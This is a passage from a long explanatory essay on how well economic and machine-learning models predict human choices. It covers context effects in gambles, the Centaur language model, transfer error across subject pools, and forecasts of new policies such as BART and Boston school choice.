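In 1,000 new problems, the unrestricted network would predict the majority's choice about 34 more times than expected utility. Guessing would get 500 right, and expected utility achieves 90% of the network's improvement over that. The network's advantage is small, considering that it requires dropping the assumption that each gamble has a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives.

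The percentages may understate the gain, partly because some of the remaining misses are probably unavoidable. If 55% of people prefer a gamble, about a quarter of random samples of 20 people will contain fewer than ten who choose it, and in those samples even a perfect model would seem wrong. The percentages also ignore the size of the majority, so a model that predicts 51% when 95% chose the gamble gets full credit. Peterson and colleagues also compared the models by mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual shares. Letting the value of one gamble depend on the other produced the largest improvement by that measure too.

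The commentary *To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021) concludes that the key problem with popular models is that they value each option in isolation. In the ladder of models, this assumption does reduce predictive accuracy the most, but the total loss is modest and recovering it takes a lot of data. With only as many problems as earlier experiments had used, models designed by researchers tended to predict better than the networks.

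### Which parts of the context mattered

Peterson and colleagues next varied what the utility of a payoff could depend on. Letting it depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble improved predictions only slightly, but letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles improved them a great deal. Letting the probability weights depend on the probabilities in both gambles improved predictions a little more.

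The mixture model brings this closer to a theory. It combines a utility function that treats gains and losses alike with one that is loss-averse, in proportions that depend on both gambles. It does the same with two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities almost unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predicted which utility function would dominate.

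For example, suppose both functions value a $15 gain at 15, but the first values a $10 loss at −10 and the second, which is loss-averse, values it at −20. If a rival gamble gives the second function a weight of 25%, the loss counts as −12.5 and an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10 is worth 1.25. If another rival raises that weight to 75%, the loss counts as −17.5 and the same gamble is worth −1.25.

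This doesn't show that any person's preferences shift in this way. The network improved most on expected utility in two kinds of problem. In one kind, every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. Suppose gamble A pays $11 or $12, B pays $9 or $10, and C pays $23 or nothing, each with even chances. If utility equals money, A and C are both worth 11.5, so the model must predict that people choose each of them over B equally often. But nearly everyone should choose A over B, since A always pays more, whereas cautious people will choose B over C. Changing the utility function doesn't help, because some risky gamble will always have the same value as A.

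People who differ in how cautious they are agree about A and B but disagree about B and C, so their combined choices look context-dependent even if each person has a fixed utility function. A network that takes both gambles as input can learn this difference between the pairs. To test the mixture model on individuals, Peterson and colleagues adjusted its parameters to each participant. Some of its advantage over prospect theory remained, but its average squared error on new choices was only 8% lower (0.058 against 0.063).

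### From the laboratory to the internet and back

The 1,000 test problems came from the same online experiment as the 9,000 used for fitting. Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings with another 1,000 problems and new participants, who were also online. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared these online choices with choices that students had made in Israeli laboratories, and tested whether networks trained on one set could predict the other. The gambles had the same format, and the online experiment had copied the laboratory interface as closely as possible.

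The laboratory data covered only 150 problems, too few to train a network from scratch, so Thomas and colleagues first trained their network on artificial choices from BEAST, a psychological model, and then on the real ones. Its predictions of the share of people choosing a gamble were typically off by about 7 percentage points on laboratory problems it had not seen and about 17 on the online test set (mean squared errors, multiplied by 100, of 0.53 and 2.77). Networks trained on the much larger online data set also transferred poorly. They predicted laboratory choices less accurately than online ones, and no better than a simpler machine-learning method did.

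The online choices were closer to an even split. When one gamble stochastically dominated the other (was at least as likely to pay any given amount or more), usually between 84% and 100% of laboratory participants chose it, compared with between 62% and 97% of online participants. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants had answered less carefully, so they added two kinds of noise to the laboratory network's predictions. They assumed that some people guess, and that the rest choose with odds closer to even than those of the laboratory participants.

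In the best fit, 27.6% of people guessed, and everyone else's log-odds were multiplied by 0.62. If 90% of laboratory participants choose a gamble, the log-odds are ln 9 = 2.20. Multiplying by 0.62 gives 1.37, or 80%. Guessers choose the gamble half the time, so the predicted online share is 0.724 × 80% + 0.276 × 50% = 72%. This correction reduced the error on the online training problems from 2.69 to 1.49, which closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory network and networks trained on the online choices.

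Thomas and colleagues estimated both numbers from the online choices, so a forecaster would have needed some data from the new setting to make the correction, though far less than to train a new network. The correction never moves a share across 50%, so it doesn't change which gamble the model expects most people to choose. As in the earlier examples of levels and rankings, the predicted direction of a choice can hold in a new setting even when the predicted percentage does not.

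Some of the difference may come from weaker preferences rather than noise, since the online participants were playing for less money and the two have the same effect in a logit model. Whatever the cause, some of what the online models learned was specific to that setting. For instance, the mixture model includes a fixed probability, learned from the data, that people choose the worse gamble when one dominates the other, and this probability partly reflects how carefully the online participants answered.

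### Pushes and pulls among items on a menu

Choices between two gambles can't show how a third option changes the balance between them. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, proposed a model for larger menus, the context dependent random utility model. It has a number u(x, z) for every ordered pair of items, which measures how much the presence of z helps or hurts x. The total for item x on menu C is

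S(x, C) = sum of u(x, z) over the other items z in C,

and the probability of choosing x is

P(x | C) = exp(S(x, C)) / [sum of exp(S(y, C)) over all items y in C].

If u(x, z) depends only on z, the formula reduces to the ordinary logit model. Otherwise, adding an item can change the odds between two others. Suppose bikes A and B have no effect on each other, so each gets half the customers. A decoy with a total of −3 then adds 0.5 to B's total and nothing to A's. The exponentials of the totals are now 1 for A, 1.65 for B and 0.05 for the decoy. B's share rises from 50% to 61%, which no random utility model with fixed utilities allows.

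The model assumes that the effects of several items add up, which keeps the number of parameters manageable. A low-rank version reduces that number further by giving each item two short lists of numbers, one for how it responds to other items and one for how it affects them. Multiplying the entries in one item's first list by the matching entries in the other's second list and adding the results gives u(x, z). The table compares these models with the ordinary logit and with a model that treats every menu separately.

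| Model | Parameters for 10 items | Parameters for 20 items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logit | 9 | 19 |
| Low-rank version, lists of two numbers | 40 | 80 |
| Context dependent model | 89 | 379 |
| Separate values for every menu | 4,097 | 9,437,185 |

Even a large data set may not determine the model's parameters. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of a single size never do. For example, if people choosing among a, b and c pick them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, the model is compatible with any split between a and b when only those two are offered. Choices from every menu of two different sizes are enough, unless one size is two items and the other is the complete set. New items are also a problem, as they are for models of bundles, because an eleventh item adds 20 parameters that choices among the first ten can't determine.

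Seshadri and colleagues tested the model on two surveys of travel in the San Francisco area, covering 5,029 trips to work and 3,157 shopping trips. They strongly rejected independence of irrelevant alternatives. On the fifth of the data they held back, the context-dependent model predicted better than both the ordinary logit and a mixture of logits that allowed for different groups of travellers. The low-rank versions did best, so the data could not support a separate number for every pair of items.

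These results show that menus carry useful information, but not that changing someone's menu would change her preferences. A traveller's options depend on where she lives and whether she owns a car, and both are related to her tastes. For instance, if people who can cycle to work also tend to live near a bus stop, the model may attribute some of their bus trips to the option to cycle. To predict the effect of a new cycle path, a planner would need to separate the effect of having that option from the effect of living near a bus stop.

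Models that describe items by their features can at least predict choices involving new items. The linear context logit, for example, adjusts the weight on each feature according to the average features of the menu. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues compared it and two models of their own with a standard logit on choices among hotels, cars, rental properties and voting districts. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to what people chose. The best context-sensitive model scored lower than the standard logit by 6.5% for hotels, 4.5% for districts, 4.4% for properties and 1.7% for cars. The hotel and property menus were designed to produce context effects, so the gains on ordinary menus may be smaller.

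### When the noise depends on the problem

In games, context may affect how well people pursue their goals more than it affects what they want. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied 93,460 decisions in 2,416 matrix games. In each game, two players choose between two options at the same time, and the payoffs depend on both choices. They scored each model on completeness, a scale on which random guessing gets 0% and an unrestricted neural network gets 100%.

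Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, reached only 22%. A model of players who think one step ahead, make errors and dislike risk reached 82% with the same parameters for every game. This model applies the logit formula to expected utilities, with a parameter η in place of σ. A higher η means a player picks the better option more reliably.

Zhu and colleagues then let a network set three parameters for each game: how many steps ahead players think, their own η and the η they expect of their opponent. Completeness rose to 97%, or 96% when the model assumed that everyone thinks two steps ahead. The model did not vary attitudes to risk between games, so this context dependence is compatible with stable tastes. Some of it could still come from tastes that the model leaves out. Inequality between the players' payoffs was one predictor of noisier choices,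 and the choices of a player who cares about fairness will appear erratic in a model that counts only her own money.

Zhu and colleagues built an index of game complexity from features like these and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new participants. People again responded less to differences in expected payoff in games that scored higher on the index. They also took longer over those games and were less sure of their answers, although both correlations were below 0.25. This is good evidence that the index works for new people and new games of the same type. Zhu and colleagues caution that in real life, payoffs and opponents' intentions are often too ambiguous to put in a table.

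### Giving the computer a theory to start from

Psychological theory can make up for limited data. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a competition to predict people's choices in 60 new gambling problems after training on 210 others. The winner was a machine learning model whose inputs included the predictions of BEAST, a psychological model, and features based on the theory behind it. In BEAST, people compare the gambles' average payoffs and also imagine a few possible outcomes of each. Some of these imagined outcomes come from comparing the gambles, so a gamble's appeal depends on the other gamble.

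The winning model predicted the next person's choices about as well as the average choices of 24 other people would. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second, doing about as well as the average of 23 people. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20, doing about as well as the average of 15.

Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with prospect theory on problems without feedback, which should have favoured prospect theory. BEAST's mean squared error was 0.0100, compared with 0.0198 for a version of prospect theory with random choice. The two models differ in many ways, so this gap does not measure the value of context alone. A 2026 article, *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*, argues that researchers can keep working within a narrow set of assumptions for decades even when other assumptions would predict better, and that open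 competitions help break the habit.

In Peterson and colleagues' comparison, BEAST did well with little data but fell behind the unrestricted network as the data grew. The hybrid model BEAST-GB seems to avoid this problem. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) reports that BEAST-GB predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted choices in new experimental contexts better than direct generalisation from the choices people had made in other contexts. This supports using the model in new settings more strongly than a good score on held-out problems would, although the decisions were still choices between gambles.

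### A language model trained on experiments

A much broader model, Centaur, predicts behaviour in any experiment that a researcher can describe in words. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They then tested it on new participants and on modified experiments. One test replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another added a third option to a task that originally had two. The most demanding test used logical reasoning problems, which they had kept out of the training data.

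The table converts their results into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to what people actually chose.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

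The specialised model did little better than guessing when the task gained a third option, while Centaur did as well as it did on familiar experiments. Training on many kinds of decision can therefore help a model predict choices when a task changes. The logical reasoning result is less impressive because, although the extra training helped, Centaur still assigned a low probability to people's answers, and Binz and colleagues had no specialised model to compare it with.

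When Centaur predicts a choice, its input normally includes the person's earlier choices in the same experiment, which can reveal a good deal about her habits and how carefully she is answering. An insurer predicting a customer's first purchase has no such record. In a harder test, Binz and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices on its own, and found that the sequences resembled human behaviour in three tasks.

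Musslick, Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur as a substitute for human participants and were less convinced. They reported, among other differences, that its choices depended on earlier trials in a different way from people's. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it. If nobody knows why a model works, it is harder to tell in advance which changes to a task will make it fail, so this objection can matter even to a forecaster who only wants accurate predictions.

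In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models propose theories, design experiments to tell them apart and revise the theory that does worse. For 25 rounds, Centaur simulated all the participants, who chose between products described by up to five numerical ratings. This use of Centaur does not require it to imitate people exactly. The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people.

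In both theories, the importance of a difference between products depends on their other differences. In a simple version of one theory, a 2-point advantage in battery life counts for 2 when it is the largest difference, but only 0.4 when the products differ by 10 points on something else. On the human data, this theory had a mean squared error of 0.034 and the other had 0.021. Two standard rules had much larger errors, 0.110 for deciding by the most reliable rating that differs and 0.161 for counting which product wins on more ratings.

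Those rules ignore the size of every difference, so beating them does not show how much the context-sensitive part contributed. Two theories that the same system developed from human choices had slightly lower errors, 0.018 each, but the system had derived them from the same ten experiments.

The task closely resembled one in Centaur's training data that used yes-or-no features instead of ratings. Jagadish and colleagues think this is probably why the simulations were good enough. They recommend switching to human participants when an experiment differs more from the training data, or when the remaining theories make similar predictions.

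## How well fitted models predict in a new domain

A high score on held-out choices from the same domain shows only that a model predicts well in that domain. To find out how well it predicts elsewhere, a researcher has to fit it in one domain and test it in another, preferably many times. Economists have done this most thoroughly with lotteries. A few have also forecast how people would respond to a new railway, subsidy or school system, and later compared the forecasts with what people did.

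### Three measures of transfer

Suppose a firm records how much people in Illinois would pay for some lotteries, fits a model to those amounts, and uses it to predict what people in California would pay for other lotteries. Andrews and colleagues define three measures for such predictions. Write e(f, S) for the average error of a prediction rule f on a sample S. Fitting a model in the old domain, A, gives a rule f_A, and fitting the same model in the new domain, B, gives a rule f_B. Then

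transfer error = e(f_A, B),

normalized transfer error = e(f_A, B) / (the lowest error in B that any of the compared models achieves when fitted in B),

transfer deterioration = e(f_A, B) / e(f_B, B).

The newest version of the paper, from March 2025, calls the second measure "transfer shortfall". The table gives an invented example with three models.

| Model | Error in California, fitted in Illinois | Error in California, fitted there | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
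|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple formula | $6 | $5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Flexible algorithm | $10 | $4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Always predicts $10 | $12 | $12 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

If the firm has no data from California, it should use the simple formula. If it can collect some, the flexible algorithm is the better choice, and its high deterioration indicates how much the new data would help. The third rule has the lowest deterioration because refitting can't change it, but its predictions are the worst.

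Normalizing helps because some domains are harder to predict than others, so a raw error of $6 might be excellent in one domain and poor in another. A domain can be harder to predict, for instance, when people disagree more about what a lottery is worth. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, adds that if the way a lottery is presented changes how people value it, no model based only on the lottery's prizes and probabilities can always be right.

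### Forty-four groups of subjects

Andrews and colleagues collected certainty equivalents from 44 pools of subjects in 14 papers. One paper supplied 30 of the pools, each from a different country. The pools ranged from 72 to 8,906 certainty equivalents, all for lotteries with two possible prizes.

The researchers fitted a one-parameter version of expected utility, a four-parameter version of prospect theory, and two general-purpose algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize exceeds $20, and predicts that a lottery's value will be the average for its group. Kernel regression predicts a lottery's value mainly from the values of similar lotteries.

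When the models were fitted and tested within a single pool, each algorithm predicted better than both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools. The margins were fairly small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger.

They then fitted each model in one pool and tested it in another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of pools. The table shows the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile across these pairs.

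| Model | Transfer error | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected utility | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

All four methods did almost as well in their best pairs as any model fitted in the new pool, but their worst pairs differed. The random forest's error in its worst pair was 33 times the lowest achievable error, compared with 6 times for prospect theory and 4.4 times for expected utility. The forest and prospect theory had similar errors in many pairs, but in the others the forest was sometimes far worse and rarely much better.

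On held-out choices from the same pool, the random forest predicted best, prospect theory second best and expected utility worst. The order reverses when the models are ranked by the 95th percentile of their normalized transfer error. A forecaster who relied on the held-out choices would therefore have picked the random forest, which was the wrong model if she mainly wanted to avoid large mistakes in a new pool.

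These ranges can also serve as forecasts. If a new pool is drawn at random from the same process that produced the first 44, a model fitted in one of those 44 and tested in the new pool has at least an 86% chance of an error within the range in the table. With n original pools, this minimum chance is 0.9 × (n − 1)/(n + 1), which approaches 90% as n grows.

Experimenters don't choose their sites at random, so the next pool may not be a random draw. Andrews and colleagues therefore checked what happens if some kinds of pool are more common among future targets than in their data. They found that no reweighting of the 44 pools would give the random forest a lower 95th percentile of normalized transfer error than prospect theory. But reweighting can't represent a domain unlike all 44.

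### New people and new lotteries

A new pool can differ from an old one in its lotteries or in how its members value the same lotteries. Andrews and colleagues separated these two differences using the data from 30 countries, where nearly everyone valued the same 28 lotteries. When they fitted a model in one country and tested it in another, the algorithms and the economic models had almost identical ranges of transfer error.

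They then regrouped the same data so that each lottery was a domain, with answers from all 30 countries. A model had to learn from one lottery and predict the value of another. The economic models outperformed the algorithms by even more than in the main test, and still predicted better when the training data included three or five lotteries.

The main data show the same pattern. In three of the 44 pools, every lottery had the same two prizes, and only the probabilities varied. When the models were trained on one of these pools, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times as large as prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times for the other pools. An algorithm trained on only one pair of prizes has no basis for predicting how people value other prizes.

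These results address only part of the argument about context. When a factor missing from the data changes, people value the same recorded option differently. For example, online participants and students in a laboratory responded differently to similar gambles. The economic models had no clear advantage in the 30-country test, which isolates this kind of change. They were better at predicting the value of unfamiliar lotteries, but a formula for lotteries contains no information about unrecorded circumstances.

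The 30-country results may also understate such changes, because differences between individuals are so large that they can hide a sizeable difference between countries. Suppose individual answers vary around their pool's average with a standard deviation of $5, and the average in a new pool is $2 higher. If the model predicts the old average, its root-mean-square error rises from $5 to √(25 + 4) = $5.39, or only 8%. Yet a $2 error could matter a great deal to a firm that wants to predict the average price people will pay.

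### Why a false but simple model can transfer better

Andrews and colleagues give an example with three pools. In the first, people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. In the second, people value the same lottery at $4. In the third, people value a different lottery, with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, at $11.

Suppose a forecaster has data only from the first pool. The power formula with r at about 0.42 fits those data exactly, and so does a decision tree that predicts $3 for every lottery. Both are off by $1 for the second pool. For the third, the formula predicts $10.87, while the tree still predicts $3, which is less than the worst prize.

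The formula predicts well here mainly because of its structure. It always values a lottery between its lowest and highest prizes, and any r of zero or more puts the third lottery's value between $10 and $11. The forecaster could have estimated r quite badly and still made a good prediction. A decision tree has no such built-in limit, so it has to learn from data that nobody values a lottery below its worst prize.

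The formula can keep this advantage even when it is false. The power formula implies that multiplying both prizes by ten multiplies the lottery's value by ten, but Holt and Laury found that people become more cautious as the stakes rise. Suppose people in the first pool would value a 50% chance of $100 at $25. The formula predicts $30, which is $5 too high. The tree predicts $3, which is $22 too low, because it has no assumption about larger prizes.

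Andrews and colleagues doubt that the main reason the algorithms transfer badly is that they are too flexible and learn quirks of the training pool. Prospect theory is flexible too, since its four parameters let it approximate many different patterns of values for two-prize lotteries. And if the algorithms had mostly learned quirks, they should also have done worse than the economic models in the 30-country test.

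When Andrews and colleagues chose the algorithms' settings by how well they predicted held-out answers within the training pool, the algorithms transferred worse than with their default settings. Training on more varied data, from three pools instead of one, narrowed the gap. This fits the finding that Centaur, which was trained on 160 experiments, still predicted well after some changes to a task.

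A false theory can also improve a flexible model when there is enough data to correct it. In *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, a neural network learned first from artificial data generated by an economic model and then from real data. It predicted option prices much better than either the economic model or a network without the theory. The theory supplies a reasonable guess where data are scarce, and the same idea applies to individual choices, although option prices come from markets.

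Simplicity alone does not make a model predict well in a new domain. A restriction is useful when it is nearly true in both domains. For example, the rule that a lottery is worth something between its best and worst prizes holds almost everywhere. Expected utility of wealth is a simple model, but its assumption that people value every gamble by their total wealth holds less widely. Rabin showed that if this model is used to explain why someone refuses a $100 bet at every wealth level, it predicts absurd caution about a $1,000 bet.

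Liang argues that a model that predicts imperfectly in many domains can be more valuable than one that predicts very accurately in a single domain, because it lets people use data from one setting to make decisions in another. Its value depends on how different the domains are.

### From one lottery to another, and from insurance to diet

The 44 pools are similar compared with the range of choices people make in ordinary life. Populations, prizes and some experimental details varied, but in every pool people stated the sure amount they found as good as a lottery with two money prizes. A forecaster can therefore use the parameters from one pool in another without adding anything to the model.

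Insurance and diet have much less in common. Suppose a forecaster knows which car insurance deductible a man chose and wants to predict whether he will eat bacon for breakfast. The insurance model has no term for bacon, so she would have to describe breakfast as a gamble with his health. She would then have to supply his beliefs about the chance of illness, the value he places on healthy years compared with a good breakfast, and how much less he cares about a harm thirty years away. She can infer almost nothing about these quantities from his deductible, and they could easily matter more than his aversion to risk. He may also eat bacon out of habit, without considering his health.

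Choices in one domain have been poor predictors of choices in another even when the domains were less distant. At Alcoa, employees' insurance choices barely predicted how they invested their retirement savings, and in the studies that Bagaïni and colleagues combined, choices in risk tasks were almost unrelated to risky habits. The lottery results are good evidence that simple formulas carry over to new pools and new lotteries, but not that they carry over to new types of decision.

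### Forecasts of new policies

In other forecasts, the people and the type of decision stay much the same, but a policy adds an option or changes the cost of an existing one. Three well-known forecasts of this kind used choice models fitted to data from before the change.

| Forecast | What changed | What stayed much the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART railway, San Francisco | Travellers gained a new way to get to work | The travellers, the city and the trip | Almost exactly right about the railway's share, partly because errors cancelled |
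| School subsidies, Mexico | Families received money if their children attended school | The families, the schools and the work available to children | The predicted effects tracked those in a randomized experiment |
| School choice, Boston | Families could choose from a different set of schools | The city, most of the schools and the way families ranked them | Mixed, mainly because of errors about who would apply |

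McFadden's team had to predict how many people would use a railway that nobody had yet ridden. They could do so because a train trip shares features with car and bus trips, such as travel time, waiting time, walking and cost. The team estimated how much these features mattered to travellers from their earlier choices. This approach depends on the new option having few important features that the old ones lack. If many people had disliked travelling through a tunnel under the bay, data on cars and buses might not have revealed it.

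The Mexican government first introduced the payments in randomly chosen villages. The economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model of how parents decide about schooling, using only data from before the payments began. They could then compare their forecast, published in 2006, with the actual difference in schooling between villages that received the payments and those that did not.

No family in the fitting data had received a subsidy, but children's wages varied, and a simplified model shows why this helps. Suppose a family has an income of y, a child could earn w by working, and the government pays s if the child attends school instead. The family has y + w to spend if the child works and y + s if the child goes to school. A family with no subsidy, an income of y + s and a child who could earn w − s faces the same choice, because it has (y + s) + (w − s) = y + w to spend if the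 child works and y + s if the child goes to school.

For example, a family with an income of 1,000 pesos, a child who could earn 300 and a subsidy of 200 for sending the child to school faces the same choice as an unsubsidized family with an income of 1,200 and a child who could earn 100. If families like the second are already in the data, the new policy is more like a new combination of familiar amounts than a new domain. This assumes that parents care only about the total they can spend and whether the child attends school. The assumption could fail if the programme also convinced parents that school was important, or if it mattered that the government paid the money to mothers.

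Andrews and colleagues cite Michael Gechter and others, who studied payments of this kind and found that models of how families decide gave better policy recommendations in new places than general-purpose algorithms did.

In 2013 Boston decided to replace its three large school zones with lists of schools based on each family's address. Parag Pathak and Peng Shi fitted models to families' earlier rankings of schools, published forecasts before families used the new lists, and later checked them. In one of the two grades they studied, a simple rule of thumb did as well as their models. But much of the forecast error came from wrong predictions about which families would apply. When Pathak and Shi used the characteristics of the actual applicants, their models beat the rule of thumb.

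As the Boston case shows, a model of what families want may be accurate and still predict the wrong enrolment because different families turn up than expected. In the BART case, the forecast of the railway's share was accurate despite mistakes about walking and buses. Whether a forecast total is right or wrong is therefore only weak evidence of whether the fitted preferences are correct.

Three cases are too few to estimate how often such forecasts succeed, especially since researchers may be more likely to publicize successes than failures. Andrews and colleagues point out that data from before and after a policy change are unlikely to be interchangeable, so a forecaster can't treat them like two random pools of subjects. She could still learn from past forecasts if each new policy change resembled the earlier ones. But with only these three forecasts, even if she measured their errors on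 a common scale, a fourth similar forecast would have a one in four chance of a larger error than any of them.

### One utility rule for eight kinds of decision

The best evidence that a single rule can predict very different choices comes from Aguiar's *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026). He used answers from the 1,000 American adults in the *Econographics* survey, who completed 26 price lists in eight domains, including known risks, ambiguous risks, losses, delayed payments, and dividing money with someone else. On each row of a list, a person chose between two options. She could switch from one to the other only once per list, so a model needed to predict only the row where she switched.

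Aguiar's method has two parts. The first is TabFM, a neural network that Google trained on artificial tables and Aguiar did not retrain. To predict a person's answer to one task, the network takes in her answers to the other 25, some background information about her, and the records of 100 other participants, including their answers to the target task. It turns all this into 2,048 numbers.

The second part is the utility rule. It compresses the 2,048 numbers to 128 with a fixed formula, takes a weighted sum, and converts the result into a number μ between 0 and 1. This is the share of rows on which the person would ideally choose the first option. If a possible way of answering the list has her choose that option on a share s of the rows, its utility is

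V = −|s − μ|.

The rule predicts the available answer with the highest utility. On a 20-row list with μ = 0.62, the ideal is 12.4 rows, so the prediction is 12. Aguiar estimated the weights from the survey answers and used the same weights for every task. He tested each prediction on people whose answers he had not used to estimate the weights. The table covers 800 of the participants.

| Prediction method | Within two rows of the actual answer | Average error in rows |
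|---|---:|---:|
| The network's own prediction | 71.04% | 2.15 |
| One utility rule for all tasks | 65.83% | 2.43 |
| The same rule, fitted without the target domain | 63.16% | 2.55 |
| Population median for the task | 40.42% | 4.07 |

One set of weights kept most of the network's accuracy across eight decision domains. When Aguiar left out a domain while estimating the weights, accuracy in that domain fell by less than three percentage points on average. This might seem surprising if people's choices in each domain followed unrelated rules.

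But even when the target domain is left out of the fitting, the network still has information about it, because the 2,048 numbers reflect 100 other people's answers to the exact task and the person's own answers to similar tasks in the same domain. Someone predicting how a customer will respond to a completely new kind of choice would have neither set of answers.

The rule may also transfer for a less interesting reason. The 2,048 numbers come from the stage just before the network makes its prediction, so they already contain most of what it has computed about the answer. Because the network uses the same final step for every task, a weighted sum that recovers its predictions in seven domains could be expected to recover them in the eighth, whether or not people apply one utility function to risk, delay and fairness. The rule then assigns the highest utility to the answer closest to the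 network's prediction, much as one can assign a utility of 1 to whatever action another model predicts.

Aguiar's harder tests use the network without the utility rule and give a better idea of how well one kind of choice predicts another.

| Answers available to the network | Network, within two rows | Median, within two rows |
|---|---:|---:|
| The person's other 25 answers, and other people's answers to the task | 69.91% | 38.58% |
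| None of the person's answers in the target domain, but other people's answers to the task | 45.81% | 40.26% |
| Nobody's answers in the target domain | 32.4% | 28.1% |

Hiding the person's own answers in the target domain removed most of the network's advantage. In a separate test on 100 people, with the method fixed in advance, the network came within two rows 50.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the median. The 95% interval for this gain ran from 2.8 to 16.5 percentage points, so people's choices in other domains contain useful information. For delayed payments, however, the median predicted better because many people gave similar answers.

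When the network had no one's answers from the target domain, its advantage nearly disappeared. The network still came within two rows slightly more often than the median, but its average error, as a share of the list's length, was almost the same (0.277 against 0.281). Of the three tests, this one is the closest to what a forecaster faces in a truly new domain, but it was exploratory and covered only 324 answers.

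The network needed other answers from the same person to predict well. When Aguiar shuffled those answers so that they came from different people, the share within two rows fell from 69.91% to 32.12%. With only background information such as age, education and test scores, the share was 31.58%. Adding five of the person's other answers raised it to 44.59%. Similarly, Alcoa employees' other insurance choices predicted each insurance choice better than demographics did.

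A person's answers may be correlated for reasons other than a shared utility function. All 26 tasks were price lists in the same survey, so someone who tends to switch near the middle of a list will be easier to predict whatever the list is about. Aguiar also tested the network on 522 people who had completed 37 psychological tasks, including tests of memory and reasoning. Its error on those tasks was about 9% lower than the error from predicting the median. Ability and attention probably explain some of that gain, and they could also make answers in the economic survey correlated.

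Aguiar also checked whether the utility rule reproduced the correlations among 12 of the survey's measures, such as risk aversion and loss aversion. The rule's correlations were in nearly the same order as those in the data, with a rank correlation of 0.939, but they were too strong, with an average absolute value of 0.266 compared with 0.167 in the data. A forecaster who relied on them would overestimate how well one kind of choice predicts another.
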